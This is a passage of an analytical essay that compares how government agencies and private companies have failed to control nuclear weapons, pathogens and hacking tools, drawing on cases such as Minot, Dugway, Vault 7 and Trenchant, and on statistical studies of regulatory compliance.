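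Nobody noticed the warheads were missing for over 36 hours, until a crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found them. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell said that there had never been an unsafe condition and that the weapons were always in the hands of American airmen. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, pointed out that the pilots might have jettisoned the missiles in bad weather or a mechanical emergency without knowing they contained plutonium. Levin's argument was better, because the airmen couldn't take special care of warheads they didn't know they had.

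The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear work. Darnell blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline among a small group at the two bases. The Defense Science Board's explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for why nobody had corrected the shortcuts. Inspectors had missed them, and some inspections required a unit to prepare as few as one aircraft. Expert panels had also warned the Pentagon for at least a decade that attention to nuclear weapons was slipping. The Air Force therefore failed as operator, and its inspectors and the Pentagon failed as overseers.

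In 2006 the military had also shipped parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan by accident. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed in 2008, noted that investigations of the two incidents had found a serious erosion of expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work. Three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board found progress but also serious remaining problems, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*. The board recommended fewer inspections, which is understandable, since inspectors had visited Minot before 2007 too but had not looked closely at ordinary work.

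### Insiders

The Pentagon counts theft as a type of nuclear weapon accident, but none of the accidents it describes was a theft. It keeps the details of one 1968 accident secret. The US government has done much worse at keeping nuclear knowledge secret than at keeping custody of its bombs.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Theodore Hall, an American recruited in his teens, both worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Without knowing about each other, they passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which closely copied it for its own first bomb in 1949. Fuchs confessed to British investigators in 1950 and went to prison. American codebreakers identified Hall from Soviet messages, but the government never prosecuted him, largely because it would have had to reveal in court that it could read them.

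Both men had authorized access to the information they gave away, so physical security would not have stopped them. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted scientists to talk freely across projects, while the Army would have preferred to keep them apart. Free discussion almost certainly sped up work on the bomb, but it also gave each spy access to more secrets.

The University of California ran Los Alamos for the Army, making it an early contractor-run site, but the Army was responsible for security. The Army had accepted Britain's word that Fuchs, who came with a British team, was reliable. The fault therefore lay mainly with the two governments, which each trusted the other's checks, rather than with the university.

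In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Bunn and Sagan report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, nobody noticed that the material was missing, and Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were responsible for these thefts too. The inference is reasonable but hard to check, because an unnoticed theft leaves little evidence of who did it. The finding also doesn't show how likely any particular employee is to steal, because estimating that would require knowing how many people had access and never stole anything.

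Insiders have also attacked the places where they worked. In one case that Bunn and Sagan describe, an insider set off explosives on a reactor's steel pressure vessel, apparently to send management a message rather than to spread radioactivity. Insiders account for a large share of thefts from heavily guarded sites outside the nuclear industry too, so the problem is not limited to governments or nuclear material.

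### Two people for a bomb, one for a war

The military's main protection against its own staff is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or with what is needed to arm one. Both people must be authorised and understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

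A letter published by the National Security Archive shows that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had a "Two-Man Policy" by 1959. In a safety study that year, Carlson considered how to guard against sabotage, psychotic behaviour and an "overzealous" officer. One proposal was to put a switch marked for war or peace behind glass, like a fire alarm. Carlson preferred a sealed bomb that gave staff as little as possible to tamper with.

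The two-person rule works only if the second person checks. Several crews handled the missiles at Minot, but each skipped its inspection or trusted the crew before it, so the extra people added no protection. Two people can also conspire, though a plotter who needs an accomplice risks asking someone who will report him.

Coded locks, which the military calls permissive action links, protect against a whole group acting without authorization. The lock blocks the bomb's arming circuit until someone enters the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where allied troops often had charge of the aircraft and missiles. With the locks, a local commander or a thief who had a bomb might be unable to use it. The Navy resisted such locks on its submarines for decades because a crew cut off from headquarters might be unable to get the code. It relied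 instead on needing many sailors to act together.

These controls all restrict people below the president. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, though he would normally consult advisers first, including the defence secretary. He identifies himself with a code he carries on a card, and officers confirm that the order came from him but are not supposed to judge whether it is wise.

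Officers may refuse an illegal order, and Aschenbrenner lists generals' willingness to do so as one restraint on an American government. The case of Major Harold Hering casts doubt on that restraint. During missile training in 1973, he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later forced him out. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, later said that in the last days of Nixon's presidency he had told commanders to check unusual orders with him. If commanders had followed that instruction, the safeguard against Nixon would have depended on an official he could dismiss.

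The usual defence of letting a US president alone order a nuclear strike is speed. If enemy missiles are on the way, the president may have only minutes to decide, and a second person whose consent was required might be dead or out of reach. This is a serious argument about retaliation but a weak one about a first strike, which can usually wait for somebody else to agree. In 2016 two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Ted Lieu, proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president could use nuclear weapons first, but Congress didn't pass their bill.

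No president has ordered an unprovoked nuclear strike, but that record, like the perfect record of the bombs' safety switches, is weaker evidence that the safeguard works than it seems. The US government's controls fit the theoretical prediction that governments would be weakest against misuse by the people in charge, since a missile crew needs two people to launch but a president can order a strike alone.

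### A regulator that was also the promoter

The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. The conflict was wider still because it also made and tested nuclear bombs, owned the factories and laboratories, and paid for medical research on radiation. An official who admitted that radiation was dangerous made the agency's other work harder.

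The conflict harmed people around the Nevada test site, where the commission began exploding bombs in 1951. It assured people living downwind that the fallout was not dangerous. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had been negligent and awarded damages to some cancer victims and their families. An appeals court overturned the award because the law bars suits against the government over its officials' policy choices. The victims got nothing until Congress chose to compensate them in 1990, a weakness in public liability that theory predicts.

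The radiation experiments were worse, because the harm was deliberate or at least knowingly risked. Doctors working for the Manhattan Project, and later for the commission, injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it. The patients generally had not agreed to this or even known about it. In a 1947 memo, the commission ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, without claiming that a foreign enemy would learn anything useful from them.

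An advisory committee appointed by President Bill Clinton investigated the work in the 1990s, and Clinton apologised to the survivors and their families in 1995. Universities and hospitals, many of them outside government, had carried out much of the work, but the commission and its predecessor had paid for it and hidden it. The agency responsible for preventing misuse of the technology was itself misusing it.

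The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 ended the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest over safety in civilian nuclear power but left it mostly in place for weapons. The act gave civilian safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and weapons work to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy three years later. Congress did not put the weapons factories under the new regulator, so the agency that needed bombs built on time still decided whether the factories were safe enough. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee them, but the board can only make recommendations.

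### Private firms in the system

Companies in the nuclear weapons system mostly run factories and handle raw materials, while the armed forces handle finished bombs. The companies' failures therefore can't be compared directly with the Air Force's, but they can help show whether a problem came from a bad operator or a bad overseer.

Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium cores for American bombs. The government owned the plant, and the aerospace company Rockwell ran it from 1975. In 1989 agents from the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant over its handling of hazardous waste. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid a fine. The Department of Energy had rewarded the company for production, paying it performance bonuses in years when its safety and environmental record was poor.

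Rockwell, the operator, broke the law, and the department failed almost as badly. Members of the grand jury wanted to charge individuals, including department officials, but prosecutors refused. The plant's problems came to court only because two other federal bodies, which did not need its plutonium, investigated.

In the 1960s the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, processed highly enriched uranium for the government. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission found that enough uranium was missing to make several bombs. Some investigators later suspected that the company's managers had helped Israel get it, but nobody has proved this and the managers denied it. Part of the missing uranium turned up in the plant's equipment and waste, and part may have leaked away over the years.

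Whatever the explanation, NUMEC failed as an operator because it couldn't account for its uranium. The commission also failed, because it had imposed few rules for guarding such material. It had assumed that companies would take care of something they had to pay for if they lost it. But NUMEC owed only the uranium's price, not compensation for the harm a bomb made from it could do to others. Shavell's judgment-proof problem usually involves a company that can't pay for the harm it might do, but here the rules didn't even require NUMEC to pay for that harm. The commission later tightened the rules.

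A. Q. Khan's theft did far more damage. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm subcontracted by Urenco, a consortium that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium. Urenco used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the kind that works in bombs. Khan's employer let him visit Urenco's plant and translate secret design documents, though his security clearance didn't justify that much access. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and warned his superiors, who did little about it. Khan left for Pakistan in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

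The subcontractor failed first, by ignoring its own access rules and Veerman's warnings. But the Dutch security services had also taken an interest in Khan before he left and didn't stop him. A former Dutch prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, later claimed that American intelligence had asked them to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. If so, the security services knew about Khan and chose to let him carry on. Security was weakest at the lowest tier of contractors, as it was again when the GAO asked American weapons contractors about their subcontractors' computers.

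The clearest recent case of shared blame is the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which stores bomb-grade uranium. Early on 28 July, three anti-nuclear protesters who had no interest in stealing anything entered the site. Oak Ridge Today reported that they had cut through three fences, painted slogans on the uranium storage building and splashed it with human blood.

The government owned Y-12, the contractor B&W Y-12 ran it, and another contractor, WSI-Oak Ridge, guarded it. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found inept responses to alarms, poorly maintained critical security equipment, and too much reliance on stopgap measures to make up for broken equipment. The operator or its guards were responsible for all of these failures.

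A smaller scandal a few weeks later revealed weaknesses in federal oversight. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that a federal inspector found a copy of a test of the guards' knowledge in a guard company official's patrol vehicle, the day before the guards were due to take it. The test had been emailed out with only a request to check that its questions suited Y-12, and without detailed instructions for keeping it secret. The inspector general partly blamed the National Nuclear Security Administration's "eyes on, hands off" approach to supervising its contractors, as quoted in Security Magazine.

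*Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, by the campaign group POGO, reports that the company fired the guard who had detained the protesters. The government also gave B&W Y-12 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract, and later chose a different company to run the plant. Being able to replace the operator is a real advantage of using contractors, since the government could not have replaced the Air Force after Minot. But the new company had the same overseer, and replacing the operator didn't by itself fix the fences and alarms. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that after the site had spent more than $50 million on better security, the inspector general found that it still had no proper method for making its security systems work together.

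## Pathogens and hacking tools held by both agencies and companies

Government bodies and companies both hold dangerous microbes and hacking tools, often for similar purposes, so government and private control are easier to compare than they are for nuclear weapons. Of the seven well-known failures below, four happened at government bodies, two at companies, and one at a site that a public institute shared with a company.

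### Batches that were supposed to be dead

In the two most similar cases, sixty years apart, a private drug company and an Army laboratory each tried to kill a dangerous microbe, tested the result, and shipped batches in which some of the microbes were still alive.

Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, was one of several companies that made the first polio vaccine, which contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Federal officials licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, the same day researchers announced the success of its trial. Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist who wrote a history of the episode, estimates that 120,000 children received Cutter vaccine with live virus in it. The vaccine gave about 40,000 of them a mild form of polio, permanently paralysed 51 and killed five. The virus also spread from the children to relatives and neighbours, paralysing 113 and killing five.

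Doctors noticed within about two weeks, because the paralysis often began in the arm that had received the injection. The government asked Cutter to withdraw the vaccine on 27 April.

Cutter had found live virus in several earlier batches and had thrown them away without working out why its process kept failing. Federal rules didn't require it to tell anyone. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory that checked vaccines, saw samples of Cutter's vaccine paralyse monkeys, but her superiors didn't tell the committee that recommended the licence.

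No one went to prison. A jury decided in 1958 that Cutter had not been negligent but made it pay damages because it had sold a product unfit for use. The health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health left office within months of the disaster, though the secretary gave her husband's illness as the reason.

The Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then shipped them to laboratories developing defences against biological attack. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates such work, that its shipment contained live spores. Dugway still had 33 of the 86 batches it had made since 2004, and new tests found live spores in 17 of them, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories, in every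 American state and nine foreign countries, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 575 shipments in all.

Dugway had used up the other 53 batches, so nobody could retest them. If live spores were as common in those as in the retested batches, about 27 of the 53 contained them.

Both operators relied on testing a small sample, which can't prove that a whole batch is dead. If 200 litres of liquid contain 100 live particles and a technician tests one litre, the chance of finding none is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent. The Army's investigators stressed this problem and added that some damaged spores might have repaired themselves after the test. They concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible.

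That would be a reasonable defence if the laboratory had shipped one bad batch, but it shipped 17. The investigators themselves found that managers had repeatedly failed to look into earlier mishaps, and that some staff had manipulated the documents certifying that spores were dead. Inspectors missed all this because they came only every two or three years, announced their visits, and checked written procedures and cleanliness rather than how the laboratory made its product. Laboratories also tended to cut back their work with dangerous microbes during inspections.

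The Army's investigators named twelve people for possible discipline, including two former commanders of Dugway. One of those commanders, William King, had "repeatedly deflected blame", according to the full review, as quoted in Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016). The Army had promoted him to general after he left Dugway. It later reprimanded him, which in effect ended his career, according to Army Times' *Army reprimands general over anthrax debacle*.

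Cutter did far more damage than Dugway, but mostly because doctors injected its product into children, while Dugway's went to laboratories. The Army's investigators concluded that Dugway's shipments never threatened public health. The difference in recipients also explains why it took two weeks to discover Cutter's mistake and up to eleven years to discover Dugway's.

Like Dugway, the Food and Drug Administration overlooked live pathogens for years. National Geographic (2016) recounts that the agency discovered it had left smallpox in a refrigerator at the National Institutes of Health since the 1970s, although officially only two places in the world still had the virus.

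### The drains at Pirbright

In August 2007, cattle on a farm in Surrey, England, caught foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads so quickly among livestock that governments kill whole herds to stop it. The virus was a laboratory strain. Both the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded research body, and Merial, a private vaccine maker, worked with that strain at the Pirbright laboratories, a few miles from the farm.

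Of the seven cases, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison, because both operators held the same virus on the same site under the same regulator. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably entered the drains in waste water, leaked into the soil through broken pipes, and left the site on builders' lorries. Merial was the likelier source because it grew far more virus than the institute did, but the two shared the drains, and nobody could prove which one the virus came from.

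The drains belonged to the institute, and investigators held it responsible for maintaining them. A review led by the biologist Brian Spratt found that people had known for several years that the pipes were old and needed replacing. The institute, Merial and the government's environment department had discussed the work at length, but nobody had provided the money.

The department also licensed and inspected the site while being one of the institute's main customers, a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. A later review recommended that the independent Health and Safety Executive take over the inspections.

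The disease reached eight farms, and the local authority decided it didn't have enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Some farmers whose herds were healthy sued because restrictions on moving animals had cost them money. A judge threw out their claims in 2009 because English law generally doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses of this kind. The defendants included a large company and a government department that could have paid damages, but they paid these farmers nothing.

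### The anthrax letters

The worst biological attack in modern American history probably began with an insider at a government laboratory. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. The spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. The first letters went out around 18 September, and doctors diagnosed the first case on 4 October.

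The FBI took almost seven years to find a culprit. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury heard the evidence.

The case against Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, began with a flask of spores that he looked after. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) said investigators had "conclusively determined" that the flask was the parent of the spores in the letters. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) accepted that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source, but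 concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

Linking the spores to the flask does not show who took them. More than a hundred people could have reached the flask or samples from it, and some samples had gone to other laboratories, including one run by the private contractor Battelle. The FBI ruled the others out and relied on circumstantial evidence against Ivins, such as unexplained hours alone in the laboratory at night. The committee did not assess that evidence. The attack therefore probably counts against the Army as an operator, whoever did it, but the case against Ivins is less certain.

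The Army could have known that Ivins was a risk. A federal judge authorised a panel to study his mental health (Virtual Biosecurity Center, *The Amerithrax Case*). The panel concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from the work. It also concluded that the Army had not followed up information he had given it permission to check. However, the panel started from the FBI's conclusion that he was guilty, and warning signs are much easier to see afterwards.

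Investigators had earlier wrongly suspected Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same institute. He spent years under public suspicion before the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Meanwhile, Ivins had helped the FBI examine the letters because he was one of the country's leading experts on anthrax.

### Tools lost by the CIA and the NSA

An exploit is software that uses a flaw in another program to break into a device. Exploits are worth most when the program's maker doesn't know about the flaw and so hasn't fixed it. Spy agencies write some exploits and buy others from companies. Like model weights, exploits are files that a thief can copy.

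In the spring of 2016, Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), stole a large collection of its hacking tools. He had helped to administer the computers that held them. The CIA found out in March 2017, when the website WikiLeaks began to publish the material as "Vault 7". The agency's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called it the largest data loss in CIA history.

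The CIA's reviewers blamed the agency's security failures as well as a disloyal employee. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020) reports that administrators shared passwords and that the unit did not separate its tools, so a person with access to one could reach the rest. The reviewers also said the CIA had been too slow to adopt safeguards that breaches at other agencies had shown it needed. According to The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*, the unit had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems and had not prepared for the exposure of its tools.

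The reviewers thought Schulte had taken as much as 34 terabytes of data, but they weren't sure, because the system did not record what its users did. They admitted that if a foreign government had received the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known. Any count of leaks from spy agencies is therefore seriously incomplete, because it mainly includes leaks by people who wanted publicity.

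SC Magazine's *Woefully lax security led to WikiLeaks Vault 7 dump* reports that the CIA had also missed warning signs about the people it trusted. Schulte had been feuding openly with a colleague and with his managers for months before he took the files. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that prosecutors had compared him to men who spied for Moscow rather than to people who leak to journalists. The CIA has not announced any punishment for the managers who let the unit's security deteriorate.

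Congress was a weak overseer. It had given the Department of Homeland Security power to order federal agencies to protect their computers, but had exempted the intelligence agencies, expecting them to do better on their own. Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called this a mistake after reading the CIA's review. He obtained the review from the Department of Justice in 2020, and only because it had been introduced as evidence in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

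The public knows much less about how the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish them. In April 2017 the group released an exploit for Microsoft Windows, and the next month attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

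Microsoft had released a patch in March, reportedly after the NSA warned it about the flaw. If so, the NSA limited the damage once it realised what it had lost. But by then it had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Many victims, including hospitals, had not installed the patch.

It is not publicly known whether an insider or an outside hacker took the tools, and no one has been convicted of taking them. Harold Martin, an employee of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton who worked at the NSA, went to prison for taking home an enormous quantity of secret files, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers. Even if they had, it would have been hard to attribute the leak solely to the agency or solely to the contractor.

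### The executive in charge of the leak inquiry

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds software flaws and sells exploits to the United States and its closest allies. Peter Williams, who became its general manager, stole eight of its tools over three years and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

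Trenchant's precautions did little to restrict Williams, who ran the company, according to court papers summarised in Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The company kept its tools on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams had "super user" access and could see everything on it, including the activity logs. He first wrote to the Russian broker in April 2022, two and a half years before the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code.

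Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and had Williams oversee it. After the inquiry, the company fired one of his subordinates, who said he had never had access to the tools. Williams let him take the blame. In June 2025 Williams signed a contract to sell an eighth tool for $500,000, and he sent the tool to the broker days before he met the FBI to discuss the thefts. At that meeting he described how an insider might get past the company's detection systems, and he later admitted using exactly that method. He confessed in August, when agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts.

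Williams pleaded burnout, depression and money troubles. Prosecutors pointed out that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the thefts.

The stolen tools spread beyond one buyer. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was selling some of the code, and the US Treasury found that Operation Zero had sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that Russian spies and Chinese criminals had used iPhone-hacking tools that L3Harris probably built. That attribution is contested, and nobody has publicly proved that those tools were among the eight stolen ones.

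The court also ordered Williams to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent, less than the $35 million prosecutors wanted, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. Trenchant was a victim of the theft, but its own controls had also failed to prevent it. The order compensated the company and its parent but not anyone hacked with the stolen tools.

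Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified "commercial products" that Trenchant could sell to any customer without government permission. Prosecutors said they were meant only for the US and selected allies. If the lawyer was right, the limit on who could buy them was mostly the company's own policy.

*Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) argues that governments can't stop buying exploits from companies, because many agencies need such tools but are too small to build them, and the NSA won't share its best ones with agencies that might use them carelessly. Uren expects tighter vetting of contractors' staff instead. That might help, but Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined the private sector, so he had the kind of background that vetting is supposed to favour.

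Uren also suggests that secrets are "arguably less likely to leak" from government spy agencies. The known cases do little to support this. The two most important American agencies in the field lost large collections of tools between 2016 and 2017, while Trenchant lost eight tools. But agencies hold more tools and attract more capable enemies, so these losses don't show that companies are safer either.

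### The seven cases together

| Case and operator | What it held | Who had access | How the failure came to light | Time to discovery | Who was punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, 1955: Cutter, a company | Poliovirus meant to be dead | Company staff, then doctors and patients | Children became paralysed | About two weeks | Cutter paid damages; nobody was jailed |
| Anthrax letters, 2001: an Army institute, on the FBI's account | Anthrax spores | More than 100 people | People fell ill | About two weeks; nearly seven years to name a culprit | Nobody; the suspect died uncharged |
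| Foot-and-mouth, 2007: a public institute and Merial | Live virus | Staff of both operators | Cattle fell ill | Probably a few weeks | Nobody |
| Dugway shipments, 2004–2015: an Army laboratory | Anthrax spores meant to be dead | Laboratory staff and 194 recipients | A private company tested its shipment | Up to 11 years | A general was reprimanded; investigators named 12 people |
| Vault 7, 2016: the CIA | Hacking tools | Staff of one unit, with shared administrator passwords | WikiLeaks published them | About a year | The thief got 40 years |
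| Shadow Brokers, 2016: the NSA | Hacking tools | Not public | The group published them | Unknown | Nobody for this leak |
| Trenchant, 2022–2025: a company | Hacking tools | Staff with access to a closed network | The FBI alerted the company | Two and a half years | The thief got 87 months |

The table can't show whether agencies or companies fail more often, because it includes only famous failures and no measure of exposure. An agency took a year to discover one theft and a company took two and a half years to discover another, but two cases are far too few to show which sector discovers thefts faster.

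In at least six of the seven cases, the first warning came from outside the operator: doctors, a farmer, a customer, the FBI or the people publishing the stolen files. (The NSA may have known of its loss before the Shadow Brokers appeared.) Selection could explain much of this, since the press rarely reports mistakes that an organisation catches early itself. But agencies and companies can both miss a serious failure for a year or more when nobody outside is visibly hurt, as happened at Dugway, the CIA and Trenchant.

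The evidence of weak oversight is stronger, because investigators documented it separately in several of the cases. The vaccine regulator did not act on a warning, Dugway's inspectors read procedures rather than watching the work, Pirbright's regulator was also its customer, and Congress exempted the CIA from outside orders about its computers. These overseers were all public, and they failed with both public and private operators. The cases provide less evidence about whether private overseers would have done better, since none of the operators had a strong one.

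Punishment depended more on intent than on sector. Schulte and Williams received prison sentences, while nobody was jailed for the accidents at Cutter, Pirbright or Dugway. In both sectors, managers who had ignored warnings mostly avoided prison and often kept their jobs.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the insiders identified in these three cases all had unusually wide access because of their expertise or seniority, and each could take what he wanted without a second person's agreement. The military's two-person rule is meant to prevent this for nuclear weapons. Ivins and Williams were also senior enough that investigators turned to them for help, and in both cases an innocent colleague came under suspicion first.

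## Statistical comparisons of public and private operators

Regulators keep records on both good and bad power plants, waterworks and chemical factories, and researchers have used these records to compare thousands of operators. Such comparisons are much fairer than a list of famous failures, though the hazards are mostly milder than anthrax or stolen exploits.

### Clean air and drinking water

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well government agencies and private firms obeyed two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. For clean air, it uses records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, 11 per cent of them government-owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18 per cent of them government-owned. For drinking water, it uses records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 89 per cent of them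 government-owned. Public and private hospitals do much the same work, so comparing them avoids the problem of comparing, for example, a town's incinerator with a company's aluminium smelter, where differences would mostly reflect the equipment.

Both analyses adjusted for factors other than ownership that might make public sites look worse. Public hospitals, for example, may serve poorer areas and so have less money for new equipment. For power plants and hospitals, the factors included size, past violations and past inspections. For water utilities, they included the number of customers, the age of the system and whether the water came from underground. Both analyses also adjusted for the state, the year, and local poverty, income, unemployment and racial make-up.

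Public facilities did worse on all four measures of compliance:

| Violation | Public compared with private | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9 per cent more likely | About one more facility in 100 each year |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | 20 per cent more likely | About one more facility in 100 each year |
| Unsafe or wrongly treated water | 14 per cent more violations | One more per utility every 50 years |
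| Failing to test water or report results | 29 per cent more violations | One more per utility every five or six years |

The percentages sound large mainly because violations were uncommon. About 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke clean-air rules in a typical year, so a 9 per cent increase is only about one percentage point. The gap in testing and reporting is probably the most informative, because a missed test is nearly always the utility's own fault, whereas a polluted river can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility.

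The clean-air result may not extend far beyond power plants and hospitals. When Konisky and Teodoro included every other kind of facility that reports to the federal government, public facilities still looked slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Regulators were also more lenient with public violators. They were about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one that had broken the same law. They were 1 per cent less likely to punish the public facility in any way, and 3 per cent less likely to take formal action against a public water utility than a private one, but either difference could easily be due to chance. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water figure still matters because their data cover almost every utility of that size. This isn't very convincing, because chance affects even complete records, for example through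 which cases an official had time to pursue.

Their explanation for both patterns is political. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but a public manager needs elected officials to approve higher bills or more spending. An agency also has less to lose by breaking the rules, since a fine only moves money between public bodies and closure is rarely a believable threat. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, note that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy.

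An agency may also be able to get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to finish the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act, but Congress then exempted the dam.

The data show which operators broke the rules but don't test this explanation directly. Only part of the explanation would apply to a government AI project, which would probably have less trouble raising money than a small town's water department but would have more powerful allies. The study also contains little evidence about national governments, since local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and the federal government owned 15. However, the water result held for federal utilities as well as local ones.

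Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* against reading the study as a simple case for privatisation. He said privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure, and that governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in 2008 that ownership made little difference to whether water systems obeyed the law. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the earlier analysis did find several differences and is broadly consistent with theirs. The gaps are small enough that the same results can be described as showing either a difference or little difference.

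### Mines and prisons

State operators have sometimes had the better record. In the early 2000s, according to China's official statistics, small township and village mines, many of them private in practice, had several times as many deaths per million tonnes of coal as the large state mines.

Ownership explains only part of that difference. The state mines had more machinery, which makes deaths per tonne a misleading measure of safety. If miners in state and village mines had the same chance of dying at work, but each state miner dug 500 tonnes a year and each village miner dug 100, the village mines would have five times as many deaths per tonne. But owners of small mines often hid deaths, so the true gap may have been wider than the official one. Oversight was also corrupt in places. In 2005 the central government had to order local officials to give up their shares in coal mines.

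Some American prisons, like the contractor-run sites of the nuclear weapons system, are run by companies under government contract. In 2016 the Justice Department's inspector general compared federal prisons of this kind with similar ones that the government ran itself. The company-run prisons had more safety and security incidents per prisoner in most of the categories examined. But they held mostly foreign citizens, so differences between the prisoners may account for some of the gap.

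### Reactors sold to private generators

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities with regulated prices sold 48 of the country's 103 power reactors to companies that charged market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money. Most of the sellers were also investor-owned, so the sales are a test of how a stronger profit motive affects safety, not of how private and state ownership compare.

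Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that were not sold. For example, if emergency shutdowns fell from 1 a year to 0.6 at the sold reactors and from 1 to 0.8 at the others, only the extra fall of 0.2 would count as an effect of the sales, because the rest would reflect improvement across the industry. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

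She looked at unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity, so the safety improvements did not come from running them less.

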